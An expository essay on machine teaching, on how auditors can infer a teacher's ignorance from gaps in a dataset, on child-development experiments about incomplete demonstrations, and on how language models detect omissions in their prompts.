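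Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the *teaching dimension* to measure this. A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled examples that fits this rule and no other candidate. The teaching dimension of a class of rules is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (the size of the smallest teaching set for c)

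The teaching set must work for every learner who considers only rules that fit the examples. This requirement prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code beforehand, such as using the third number to stand for the third rule.

*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates the definition of teaching dimension with cut-offs on the whole numbers from 1 to 10. To teach a cut-off of 9, the teacher shows 8 as negative and 9 as positive. A cut-off of 1 or 11 takes only one example, but the teaching dimension is 2 because it is set by the cut-offs that need the most examples. If the cut-off can be any real number, the teaching dimension is infinite, because another cut-off always fits between the closest negative and positive examples. Two examples can still bring the learner arbitrarily close to the correct cut-off.

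Some learners do not keep every rule that fits the examples. A *support vector machine*, in its basic form, puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Liu and Zhu note that a teacher can therefore convey a cut-off exactly with any two examples at equal distances on opposite sides of it. For a cut-off of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 work as well as 0.499 and 0.501. Even when examples have a thousand features instead of one, the teacher needs only two points that mirror each other across the boundary.

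Teaching the exact parameters can take more examples than teaching only the boundary. For models without an offset term, Liu and Zhu find that *ridge regression*, which fits a linear formula and penalises large coefficients, needs one example. A support vector machine needs λ‖θ\*‖² examples and logistic regression needs about 3.6 times as many, both rounded up. If λ‖θ\*‖² is 4, the numbers are 4 and 15. The sets that Liu and Zhu construct for these two learners repeat a single example, because the examples only have to outweigh the learner's penalty on large parameters. The size and variety of a dataset can therefore depend on the learner's settings and have little to do with how much the teacher knows.

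A small dataset can show that a teacher knows the concept, so small size alone does not show ignorance. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 would fall on opposite sides of 0.5 and within 0.001 of each other about once in a million pairs. A teacher who shows such a pair with the right labels almost certainly knows where the cut-off is.

### Learners who expect a good teacher

A learner who knows that the teacher is choosing examples efficiently needs even fewer. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) gives an example, restated here with products. A company sells 50 products and has recalled at most one of them. To teach that it has recalled product 17, a teacher shows only that product, labelled "recalled". To teach that there is no recall, the teacher has to show all 50 labelled "not recalled", because any product left out might be the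 recalled one. But a learner who expects a helpful teacher needs only one example. If the teacher shows product 3 as "not recalled", the learner concludes that there is no recall, because a teacher with a recall to report would have shown the recalled product.

*Recursive teaching* turns this reasoning into a general procedure. Teacher and learner both find the rules with the smallest teaching sets and set those rules aside. They then recalculate the teaching sets for the remaining rules, which now only need to be distinguished from each other, and repeat this until no rules are left. With the 50 products, the rules that name a recalled product are set aside first, and each takes one example to teach. Only "no recall" remains, so its teaching set is empty, and a learner who receives no examples concludes that there is no recall. The recursive teaching dimension, which is the largest number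 of examples that any rule needs under this procedure, is 1 here, while the ordinary teaching dimension is 50.

As in the card game, this works only if the teacher is well informed. A support team that does not know about the recall of product 17 will not show a recalled product either, so the learner will conclude that all 50 are safe.

Something similar happens with rules that combine yes-or-no features. Suppose a team records whether each e-mail has an unknown sender, a link, an attachment and English text. The rule is that e-mails with both an unknown sender and a link are spam. A learner who assumes nothing about the teacher needs four well-chosen examples. Under recursive teaching, two are enough, however many features there are. The teacher shows two spam e-mails that both have an unknown sender and a link but differ in every other feature, and the learner infers that only the shared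 features matter. But if the team reads only English, both examples will be in English, and the learner will make English part of the rule.

*Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) generalises the idea. The teacher and the learner share an order of preference among the rules, and the learner picks the most preferred rule that fits the examples. The teacher only has to exclude the other rules that the learner does not rank below the target. With finitely many rules, the best order of preference requires as many examples as recursive teaching. With infinitely many, it can require fewer. For example, the rules might be all the intervals that run from 0 to some number a below 1. If the learner prefers shorter intervals, one positive example at a is enough, because the example excludes every shorter interval and the preference excludes every longer one. Recursive teaching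 would need infinitely many examples. The paper also shows that six examples are enough to teach a flat boundary in a space with any number of dimensions.

Conclusions drawn from missing examples can fail when somebody combines datasets. Zilles and colleagues discuss a condition that guards against this, which is that a learner who reaches the right rule from a teaching set must still reach it after somebody adds other correctly labelled examples. Recursive and preference-based teaching meet the condition, but *subset teaching*, which they also propose, does not. Suppose a rule labels the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and either every number from some starting point upward is positive or none is. Under subset teaching, a teacher may show 1 as negative to mean "they start at 2", or 3 as positive to mean "they start at 3". If a dataset contains both examples, they fit both rules, and the learner cannot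 tell which one the teacher meant. Zilles and colleagues consider the condition too strict for some kinds of cooperation, but it is sensible for training sets that several teams put together.

### A supervisor who drops the uncertain cases

Suppose a supervisor is labelling 200 numbers, evenly spaced from 0.0025 to 0.9975, as above or below a cut-off. The true cut-off is 0.5, but the supervisor knows only roughly where it lies. The supervisor drops the 20 numbers within 0.05 of the cut-off, being unsure how to label them, and labels the other 180 correctly.

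The dataset now has a gap between 0.4475 and 0.5525, and chance is an implausible explanation. A number drawn at random misses the band from 0.45 to 0.55 with probability 0.9, so 180 independent draws all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁸⁰, or about 6 in a billion. If someone noticed the band only after looking through the data, the relevant probability is that of an empty stretch of that width appearing anywhere, which is still only about one in a million.

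These figures show only that the supervisor did not choose examples at random. An informed teacher would not choose at random either, so we also have to compare the dataset with one such a teacher would produce.

| Dataset | Examples | Distance between the closest opposite labels | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 numbers | 200 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Informed teacher who picks from the 200 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
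| Informed teacher who can use any number | 2 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Supervisor who drops the uncertain band | 180 | 0.105 | 0.0525 |

The last column gives the largest possible error, which is how far the learner's cut-off could be from 0.5 if the learner may pick any cut-off that fits the examples. The informed teacher who picks from the 200 numbers leaves out 198 without increasing this error. The supervisor leaves out only 20, and the error becomes 21 times as large.

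Saving effort does not explain the supervisor's choice. The other 178 examples add nothing to what the learner can infer from 0.4475 and 0.5525. A supervisor who labelled 178 redundant examples could have labelled two more near the cut-off, unless those two were much harder to label.

### What to compare a gap with

Anyone auditing a dataset should compare its gaps with what an informed teacher of the same learner would leave out. Comparing it with a complete dataset gives the wrong answer here, because the supervisor's dataset is 90% complete and the informed teacher's only 1%, although the supervisor is the one who does not know where the cut-off is.

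The auditor can often make this comparison without knowing the right answer. Zhu and colleagues observe that a learning program can identify what a good teaching set looks like before it learns the target. It could show a human teacher, for example, how to teach a cut-off of 0.3 by labelling 0.29 negative and 0.31 positive. An auditor can likewise find the closest pair of examples with opposite labels and compare the distance between them with the usual spacing. In the supervisor's dataset, that distance is 0.105 and the usual spacing is 0.005. In a set of answered customer questions, the auditor might look for nearly identical requests with different correct answers, such as a refund claim on the last permitted day and one on the day after.

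The result depends on the learner. A support vector machine trained on the 180 numbers would put the cut-off at 0.5, halfway between 0.4475 and 0.5525. A fully informed teacher of this learner might leave the same gap, so the width of the gap is much weaker evidence about the supervisor. Its position might be stronger evidence. If the supervisor had been unsure about the numbers from 0.44 to 0.52 instead, the machine would have put the cut-off at 0.48, which an informed teacher would have prevented. But only an auditor who already knows that the cut-off is 0.5 can spot this mistake.

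As with the customs questions, an informed supervisor may have another reason for the gap, such as a company policy against ambiguous examples. Suppose the auditor is at first 80% sure that the supervisor can label numbers near the cut-off, and supervisors who cannot label these numbers always leave them out. If one in twenty of those who can label them also leave them out, the gap lowers the auditor's belief to 17%. If half do, it lowers it only to 67%. This calculation doesn't use the figure of 6 in a billion, because neither kind of supervisor picks numbers at random.

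The best teaching set for a realistic learner is hard to find. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest one amounts to the *minimum set cover* problem. Each example excludes some of the wrong rules, and the teacher has to exclude all of them with as few examples as possible. Nobody knows a fast method that always solves large cases of this problem. Caro (2021) proves a more basic limit in *Undecidability of Learnability*, which is that no algorithm can decide for every infinite class of rules whether a finite number of examples is enough to teach them. With a finite list of N rules, N − 1 examples are always enough, because the teacher can exclude the wrong rules one at a time.

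Auditors therefore have to approximate the informed teacher, and one way is to train a neural network to teach. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, first trained a student network on random examples and then trained a second network to teach it. In a version of the rectangle game that used only points inside the rectangle, the teacher network learned to show two points close to opposite corners, as people do. When they trained both networks together, the student still learned the rectangles from two examples, but the examples followed no pattern that people could recognise. An audit therefore needs to train the learner first and keep it fixed while training the teacher, because otherwise the two may develop a private code unrelated to the dataset being audited.

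An informed teacher may also know only some of the situations the learner will face. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) presents a method for choosing the environments and feedback from which an agent learns what to aim for. To keep the problem manageable, the method minimises the agent's errors in a known set of training environments and assumes that later environments come from the same distribution. If they do not, even a teacher who solves this problem perfectly may leave out examples the agent later needs.

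### When the teacher misjudges the learner

A teacher who knows the subject perfectly can still choose bad examples by misjudging the learner. Zhu and colleagues describe a teacher who wants a ridge regression to learn the line y = x, which has a slope of 1. Ridge regression shrinks slopes towards zero, and from a single example it learns the slope xy/(x² + λ). The teacher believes λ is 1 and shows x = 1 with y = 2, which gives a slope of 2/(1 + 1) = 1. If λ is really 2, the learner learns a slope of 2/3.

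An auditor could also mistake this example's label for an error, because the true value of y at x = 1 is 1. The teacher exaggerated the label on purpose to offset the learner's penalty. If the learner knows which λ the teacher assumed, it can correct the example to y = 3 and learn the right slope. If the teacher knows that the learner uses ridge regression but does not know λ, no finite dataset is sure to teach the slope exactly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the teacher could then test the learner on new inputs and estimate λ from its answers.

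A teacher who is wrong about the kind of learner it has can also leave a wide gap in its examples. If it expects a support vector machine, it may show only 0.2 and 0.8 to teach a cut-off of 0.5. A learner that accepts any cut-off that fits could then be wrong by up to 0.3. An auditor of this dataset may conclude that the teacher cannot label the numbers between 0.2 and 0.8, even though it can label all of them. One dataset also generally cannot teach several different learners perfectly. Zhu and colleagues propose that the teacher of such a group choose examples for the worst or the average learner, which leaves some of the others with examples that suit them badly.

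Most work on machine teaching also assumes that the learner can apply every rule without mistakes. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) drops this assumption because people and language models make such mistakes. Suppose a teacher shows 27 as a positive example of "numbers that end in 7". This should rule out "prime numbers", but a learner who mistakes 27 for a prime will keep that rule. The teacher would do better to show 13 as a negative example, since learners are less likely to misjudge whether 13 is prime.

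Telle and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, because stronger models hardly ever make mistakes on the divisions they used. They also limited how much it could reason. For each number up to 1,000, they asked the model 20 times whether 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17 divides it, and recorded how often the model was wrong. They then took numbers that only one of the five divides, used each as a single teaching example, and asked the model 100 times which of the five divides it. When the model had made few mistakes about a number in the first test, it was wrong less than 10% of the time in the second, and often never. A teacher who ignored these mistakes could pick numbers on which the model failed more than half the time, and sometimes every time. The error rates in the two tests were less closely related when the model had to combine a positive and a negative example.

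A well-informed teacher of GPT-5-nano would therefore leave out many numbers the model has trouble dividing. An auditor might mistake this for a gap in the teacher's own arithmetic, especially if the dataset is later given to a stronger model that divides those numbers easily. Before treating missing hard examples as evidence about the teacher, the auditor should find out which model the teacher was teaching and test that model on similar examples.

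## What children and adults conclude from incomplete teaching

The calculations so far describe how learners ought to reason about a teacher's omissions. Psychologists have tested how people do reason about them, mostly using toys with hidden functions. Suppose an adult shows a child only that a toy squeaks, but the toy can also light up and play music. The child might conclude that there is more to find, that the adult is unhelpful, or that the adult does not know about the lights and music.

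A child only has to doubt that the demonstration was complete to suspect that there is more to find. Judging the adult unhelpful requires believing that the adult knew about the lights and could have shown them, while judging the adult ignorant requires believing that an adult who knew about them would probably have shown them.

### Exploring a toy after a demonstration

In the first of two experiments by Bonawitz and colleagues, 85 children aged four to six played with a board of coloured pipes that could squeak, light up, play notes and show children their reversed reflection. The experimenter told 25 children she would show them how her toy worked, and pulled a tube twice to make it squeak. She gave 20 others the same demonstration but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With another 20, she said she had just found the toy, and made it squeak as if by accident.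 The last 20 saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

| Average per child | Full lesson | Lesson broken off | Adult seemed not to know the toy | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing time | 119 s | 180 s | 133 s | 206 s |
| Different actions tried | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Different actions in the first minute | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
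| Share of playing time on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The children who had a full lesson explored least on every measure. A simple example shows why the other two demonstrations should have less effect. Suppose a child thinks the toy is equally likely to squeak only or to squeak and light up. If a helpful adult who knows the toy gives a full lesson and shows only the squeak, the child can rule out the light. An adult with time to show only one function would always show the squeak if the toy did nothing else, but only half the time if it also lit up. Seeing the squeak then lowers the child's belief in the light from 50% to 33%. An adult who sets off the squeaker by accident is equally likely to do so with either toy, so the belief stays at 50%.

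The time the children spent on the squeaker and the number of actions in the first minute follow this order, but the number of functions they found does not. Bonawitz and colleagues compared the children who had a full lesson with the average of the other groups, so they did not test the order. A teacher who had to stop and one who seems ignorant both give the child a reason to think there is more to find, but we can't tell from this comparison whether children treat them differently.

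The children were also drawing conclusions about the toy, and nobody asked them what they thought of the experimenter. Her words made it fairly clear whether she knew how the toy worked, and the children used this to decide how much was left to discover.

The second experiment tested whether a lesson has the same effect on a child who only overhears it. The experimenter taught some of the 64 preschoolers directly. Some watched her teach another child two metres away, and some watched her teach their own parent. The rest heard her tell herself that she liked to make the toy squeak. Children taught directly tried an average of 3.1 different actions, and those who overheard another child's lesson tried 3.9, not many more. Those who overheard their parent's lesson tried 5.3, and those who heard the experimenter talk to herself tried 5.1.

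Bonawitz and colleagues explain this by what the children thought the other learner knew. The children could expect a lesson for another child to leave out only what the toy does not do, while a lesson for an adult might also leave out what adults already know or would not care about. The researchers concede that the children may have attended less closely to their parent's lesson, although these children learned to work the squeaker equally well.

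The effect of a demonstration on exploration may also depend on the setting. Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*, moved the task online. Children aged three to seven watched one teacher demonstrate a virtual toy on purpose and another set off a different toy by accident, and had up to 90 seconds to click on each. The deliberate demonstration did not have the expected effect on their exploration. Besides being online, the study differed from the original in showing each child both kinds of demonstration.

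### Rating a teacher who leaves things out

In other experiments, children judge the teacher directly. Gweon and Asaba, in *Order Matters*, describe a 2014 experiment in which 6- and 7-year-olds first explored a toy and found all its functions. They then watched a puppet teach another puppet about the toy by showing one function. For some children this was the toy's only function, and for others the toy had three more. The children rated the teaching puppet lower if it had left functions out, and the difference was large (1.1 standard deviations).

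When the puppet again showed one function, this time of a second toy, six-year-olds explored that toy more broadly if the puppet had left out functions of the first. They did not know what the second toy could do, so they were using the puppet's earlier omission to judge whether there was more to find.

Gweon and Asaba repeated the rating task with videos and had each child rate two puppet teachers on a scale from 0 to 20. One puppet showed a toy's only function, and the other showed one of four functions. Half of the children saw the complete demonstration first. The table shows the results for 28 children aged six or seven and 64 aged four or five.

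| Age | Which demonstration came first | Rating of the complete teacher | Rating of the incomplete teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | Complete | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| 6–7 | Incomplete | 15.9 | 8.6 |
| 5 | Complete | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| 5 | Incomplete | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| 4 | Complete | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| 4 | Incomplete | 16.8 | 15.0 |

The older children rated the incomplete teacher lower whichever teacher they saw first, and most of those who explained their ratings mentioned the missing functions. The younger children rated the incomplete teacher lower only if they had already seen a complete demonstration. Otherwise they gave both teachers similar ratings, even though they knew that the toy had four functions and had seen the puppet show only one.

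Younger children do not give a high rating to just any teacher they see first. When Gweon and Asaba had 12 other children first rate a teacher who called a ball a cup, the average rating was only 9.6. Another 18 children first rated a puppet that named objects correctly, but they still did not rate the incomplete teacher significantly lower than the complete one. When 32 four-year-olds watched both demonstrations before choosing the better teacher, however, 72% chose the complete one, and the order of the demonstrations made no clear difference.

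Gweon and Asaba suggest that young children struggle to think of what the teacher could have done instead. The evidence for the younger children is weaker than it looks in the table, because Gweon and Asaba excluded 34 of them for not rating a teacher who named objects correctly higher than one who did not. The pattern remained when they included these children.

In all these rating experiments, the children had seen everything the toy could do, so they already knew what the teacher had left out. In Gweon and Asaba's videos, the puppet also said that it knew all about the toy, so the children only had to notice that the puppet could have shown more and rate it lower for that. The low ratings are good evidence that the children found the teacher unhelpful, but not that they could have detected the omission without already knowing what the toy could do, or that they would have attributed it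 to the teacher's ignorance.

*The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026) points out that the omission was also misleading. A learner who trusted the demonstration would wrongly conclude that the toy had only one function. The children therefore had two reasons to rate the teacher lower, because the demonstration gave little information and also implied something false.

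### Judging a speaker without knowing the truth

Bernard and colleagues removed both problems by asking children about things that do not exist. In their first study, 225 children aged nearly four to eleven watched a rabbit and a cow explain made-up words. One animal always said something like "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is certainly true but useless. In the test condition, which included 115 of the children, the other animal said something like "a dibleur is a bird", which is informative but might be false.

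Being useful conflicts with being safe from error, because the more a claim tells the listener, the more ways it can be wrong. If dibleurs turn out to have black beaks, "a dibleur is a bird with a very long yellow beak" is false, while "a dibleur is a bird" may still be true. A child who cared only about accuracy should therefore prefer the animal that repeated the word.

The children preferred the informative animal. They asked it more often and accepted its answers more often, and 98 out of 114 called it the better explainer. This preference carried over to a new task, in which the two animals gave different made-up names to an unfamiliar object. The preference appeared on some measures by age four and on all of them by age five.

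The other 110 children heard the animals explain familiar words. One animal said things like "a shoe is a shoe", and the other said things like "a bird is a shoe". The preference reversed, with children now choosing the repetitive animal and trusting it about unfamiliar objects too. So children accept a risk of error to learn something new, but not from somebody they have heard say something obviously false. Only the children over nine had no preference about which animal to ask about the familiar words, perhaps because neither had anything to teach them.

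The children may have preferred the informative animal only because they wanted an answer, so their preference does not show what they thought it knew. In a second study, Bernard and colleagues therefore asked 159 children aged four to ten which of two speakers knew more about a made-up thing. Each child judged 16 pairs, four of each kind below, with new speakers and a new word every time.

| What differs | Less informative speaker | More informative speaker | Age from which children reliably chose the more informative speaker |
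|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition or information | "Dibleurs are dibleurs" | "Dibleurs are birds" | All ages tested |
| Amount of detail | "Dibleurs are birds" | "Dibleurs are birds with a very long yellow beak" | All ages tested |
| Detail, and the speakers disagree | "Dibleurs are fruits" | "Dibleurs are birds with a very long yellow beak" | 5 years 1 month |
| Useful or obvious detail | "Dibleurs are birds with eyes and a beak" | "Dibleurs are birds with a very long yellow beak" | 4 years 10 months |

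The children chose the more informative speaker more often than chance in all four cases. They were not just picking the longer answer, because in the last case the less informative speaker used more words. Those words added no information, since every bird has eyes and a beak. Bernard and colleagues call the underlying belief the *quantity-competence presumption*: other things being equal, somebody who gives more information knows more.

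Bayes' rule shows when this presumption is reasonable. Suppose a child starts out 50% sure that a speaker knows what a dibleur is, and expects speakers to answer as follows.

| Answer | Chance if the speaker knows | Chance if the speaker does not know | Child's belief that the speaker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dibleur is a dibleur" | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| "A dibleur is a bird" | 35% | 30% | 54% |
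| "A dibleur is a bird with a very long yellow beak" | 60% | 10% | 86% |

The detailed answer is good evidence that the speaker is informed only because ignorant speakers rarely invent one. If they did so 60% of the time, as often as informed speakers give a true one, the child's belief that the speaker is informed would stay at 50%. Bernard and colleagues give the example of large language models, which can quickly produce informative answers in many fields and may seem competent before anybody has checked them. They also note that adults tend to dismiss implausibly precise advice.

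A speaker who seems to know a lot may still be a bad teacher. In *Jargon Jinx*, children aged six to nine judged teachers who explained how to repair an unfamiliar mechanism. The children did not take into account that jargon is no use to a student who knows nothing about the subject, even though it may suggest expertise. Children this age may therefore choose a teacher more for how expert the teacher sounds than for how much they could learn.

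The second study is the most direct evidence that children infer how much somebody knows from how little they say, but the children always compared two speakers, so we don't know whether they would have thought a speaker ignorant after hearing only one. They may have simply associated more information with more knowledge, without thinking about why anyone would say less. Because the question was "who knows more?", they also couldn't indicate that a speaker might be keeping something back. Bernard and colleagues leave open whether and how children distinguish withholding from ignorance.

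### Not knowing and not showing

Other experiments separate ignorance from unwillingness by showing people what the teacher knew. *Didn't know, or didn't show?* (Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon, 2017) analyzed ratings from 24 four- and five-year-olds who had tried a toy with four functions themselves. The children watched teachers explore the toy until a learner came in and asked how it worked. By then, some teachers had found all four functions, while one had found only a beep. The children first saw a teacher who showed the learner everything, and the experimenter told them that this was a good teacher. They then rated four other teachers from 0 to 20.

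| What the teacher knew | What the teacher showed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| All four functions | Two songs | 12.1 |
| All four functions | A beep and a static noise | 11.9 |
| All four functions | A beep | 7.8 |
| Only the beep | A beep | 11.5 |

The children rated the teacher who knew only the beep 3.7 points higher than the one who knew everything but showed only the beep, and 17 of the 24 rated the less knowledgeable teacher higher. They therefore judged the same demonstration by what each teacher could have shown. They did not rate the teacher who showed the songs higher than the one who showed the noises, although other children had found the songs much more fun.

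Later experiments weaken this result. Bass, Bonawitz and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of information utility and teachers' knowledge*, found that preschoolers' ratings of teachers matched a Bayesian model's predictions in two experiments, but an attempt to replicate this with 24 more preschoolers failed. The researchers then tested 24 children aged seven and eight, who did distinguish teachers by how much they showed and how valuable it was. How well these children accounted for the teacher's knowledge was related to whether they mentioned it when explaining their ratings. It is therefore unclear whether preschoolers can reliably excuse a teacher for not knowing something, and even some older children may not consider what the teacher knows.

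Adults excuse ignorance, but not completely. *Not by number alone*, by Bass and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,024 adults rated teachers. A teacher who knew two functions and showed both got higher ratings than one who knew one function and showed it. Neither had held anything back, so the adults were still considering how much the learner was taught. Among teachers who showed two functions, the usefulness of the functions affected ratings only when the teacher knew more than two. When the teacher knew only two, it made no difference whether they were the time and the weather or a beep and a greeting.

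Each participant rated the teacher twice, and between the ratings answered questions about what the teacher had discovered and taught and how good his intentions were. Among people who saw a teacher show a single function, the second rating was higher than the first by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale if he knew only that function, and by 0.25 if he knew two. It was 0.12 lower if he knew all four. People apparently do not give full weight to a teacher's ignorance until someone draws their attention to it. The experiment excluded 462 participants, about 30% of the total, because of their answers to questions about what the teacher had discovered and taught.

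A teacher who leaves out something they know is not always at fault, because the learner may not need it. In an experiment by Bass and colleagues (2017), a toy had 20 buttons, of which only three worked. When the learner already expected most of the buttons to do nothing, children preferred a teacher who showed only the three working buttons to one who pressed all 20.

Teachers can also omit things because they are not thinking about the learner. Bass, Espinoza and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Without Thinking*, found that US adults thought less of teachers who seemed to teach without much thought, for example by giving every student the same feedback. In the online study from 2025, Bass and colleagues had children watch one teacher give three students identical comments on their drawings and another give each student a different comment. Children who were better at reasoning about other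 people's beliefs and knowledge were also better at noticing which teacher was not thinking carefully, even after allowing for age. A support team that pastes the same template into hundreds of answers may likewise leave out customs duties through inattention, even though it knows the rules and is not trying to hide anything.

### What participants had to infer

The experiments differ in how much they told participants about the subject and the teacher.

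| Experiment | Did participants know what was missing? | Did they know what the teacher knew? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues, first experiment | No | Roughly, from what she said | There is more to find, unless a knowledgeable teacher has finished a lesson |
| Gweon and Asaba | Yes | Yes, the puppet claimed to know everything | The teacher is unhelpful |
| Bass and colleagues, adults | Yes | Yes, they saw what he discovered | The teacher is less helpful if he knew more than he showed |
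| Bernard and colleagues, second study | No | No | The speaker who says less knows less |

Only the children in Bernard and colleagues' second study had to infer what a speaker knew solely from how much information the speaker gave. Readers in the experiment on political silence also had to interpret a refusal to answer, but they judged whether the tax reforms had worked, not what the politician knew.

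A more direct experiment would show learners an incomplete set of examples and ask separately whether the teacher knows the missing topic and whether the teacher would share it. Learners would see how the teacher had behaved on other topics, but not what the teacher had discovered. Some teachers would have been more forthcoming than others.

Bayes' rule predicts how an ideal participant would answer. Suppose people are at first 80% sure that the teacher knows a topic and 70% sure that the teacher is willing to share knowledge. A teacher who is both knowledgeable and willing leaves the topic out 10% of the time, and a teacher who lacks either quality always leaves it out. The omission then raises the probability that the teacher does not know the topic from 20% to 40%, and the probability that the teacher knows it but is unwilling to share it from 24% to 48%. If the teacher had shared enough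 on other topics to make people 95% sure of the teacher's willingness, the same omission would raise the probability of ignorance from 20% to 63%, and the probability that the teacher knows the topic but is unwilling to share it would be only 13%. People who give the same answers in both cases would be treating the omission as a sign of ignorance without considering why the teacher might have left the topic out.

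## Whether language models notice selection and omission in a prompt

Suppose someone gives a language model the support team's 100 answers and asks what the team does not know. To answer "customs duties", the model has to notice that the topic is missing, judge from how the team picked the answers whether a team that understood the topic would have included it, and draw a conclusion about the team rather than the company or its customers. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, in experiments that put all the examples or records in the *prompt*, the text a model receives before it answers.

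### How somebody chose the examples

Padmanabhan and colleagues played the number game with Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. They also made a version with cities, in which Frankfurt and Marseille could be examples of European cities or of cities in the northern hemisphere. For each set of examples, the researchers checked which possible rule best matched the model's yes-or-no answers.

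One set of examples was 93, 43, 83 and 53. These numbers fit both "odd numbers", which has 50 members up to 100, and "numbers ending in 3", which has 10. A learner who assumes strong sampling should therefore favour the narrower rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. People strongly favoured it, but GPT-4o did not when asked directly. Most of the models' direct answers matched the narrowest rule no better than random answers did, and extra examples barely helped. The models also said yes too readily. Llama-3-8B said yes to 85% of the questions about numbers, compared with 24% for people.

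The results changed when the prompt listed the properties of each number, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2. GPT-4o then behaved much like people and preferred the narrowest rule more strongly as the number of examples grew. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B improved mainly on cities, GPT-3.5 improved only in part, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern. GPT-4o could already identify the properties of numbers almost perfectly when the researchers asked about them separately, but it apparently did not use them as candidate rules until the prompt listed them.

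Nobody seems to have repeated this test on models from 2026. Bazigaran and Sohn tested a somewhat different model, OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers. On their scale, where a lower score means a closer match, the Bayesian model with the size principle scored 0.56 against o1-mini, and the version without it scored 0.65. Concept size therefore seems to affect o1-mini's answers even with a bare prompt. The best fit, at 0.42, came from a version that ignores the prior and picks whichever rule makes the examples most likely, which is always the smallest rule that fits. After a single example such as 10, the smallest rule is "10 and nothing else", and o1-mini rarely accepted any other number. A learner that always picks the smallest rule would treat every gap in a dataset as a boundary of the concept.

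Neither study gave models the same examples with different accounts of where they came from, as Shafto and colleagues did with people in their widget experiment. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a model prefers narrow rules because it reasons about sampling or just because it favours narrow categories.

Another test of this sensitivity is whether carefully chosen examples help a model more than arbitrary ones. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), a message gives the name and definition of a criterion, followed by lists of examples that do and do not satisfy it. No method of choosing or writing the examples beat arbitrary examples with the same kind of label. In one version, adding chosen examples raised the information recovered from 0.046 to 0.048 bits, although 131 of the 236 criteria received no examples. If models interpreted examples as the learners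 in the rectangle game did, good choices should have conveyed more, but the definition may already have contained most of what the models could use.

A test that compares two selections of examples also has to control for their order. *Order Matters: Rethinking Prompt Construction in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that replacing the examples in a prompt changed scores only about 14% more than shuffling the same examples did. The difference was 9% for classification and 46% for open-ended answers. If each selection is tested in only one order, an experimenter could easily mistake an effect of order for an effect of selection.

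### Finding what is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. A simple program could do this perfectly. A model got a high score only if it listed most of the missing lines and few others. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, scored 71.2%, GPT-4o scored 42.0% and Mixtral-8x7B scored 14.7%. No model scored above 40% on the software changes.

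Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting any, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on software changes. They suspect that the difference comes from *attention*, the mechanism by which most language models weigh the pieces of text in their input, because a deleted line leaves no text to weigh. To test this, they put a placeholder wherever they had deleted something.

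| Average score | No placeholder | The words "missing line" | Ten underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% | 54.5% |

The two placeholders raised scores by about 16 percentage points on average. (Fu and colleagues report 35.7%, relative to the score without placeholders.) The result fits their explanation but does not prove it, because a placeholder also shows where to look and how many lines to look for, which would help any reader. A log of the customs questions that a support team skipped would do something similar for a dataset by recording its omissions as text.

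These scores come from models available by mid-2025, and current models may do much better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a harder task, where the model has no complete copy to compare with. The models checked medical notes against the transcript of a consultation. The researchers took correct notes and either deleted a fact (293 cases) or added or altered one (202 cases), then measured how often a judge model scored the flawed note below the correct one. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight simple judge designs, the judge scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one was deleted.

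In practice, a judge sees one note and must decide whether to flag it. The design that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with a deletion and 6.5% of the correct notes, which is hardly better than flagging at random. Asking the judge to check for completeness, taking eight votes, and rewriting the prompt automatically did not make the judge usable.

Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. A multi-step program that did this flagged 24.6% of the notes with a deletion and 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Neither method worked when the note restated the deleted fact somewhere else. With the single prompt, the judge also needed room to reason, which the eight simple designs did not provide, so listing the facts may not explain all of the improvement. But Fox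 and colleagues found the same imbalance in a model from Google's Gemini family that did reason. It scored 95% and 96% on added or altered facts, and 55% and 68% on deleted ones.

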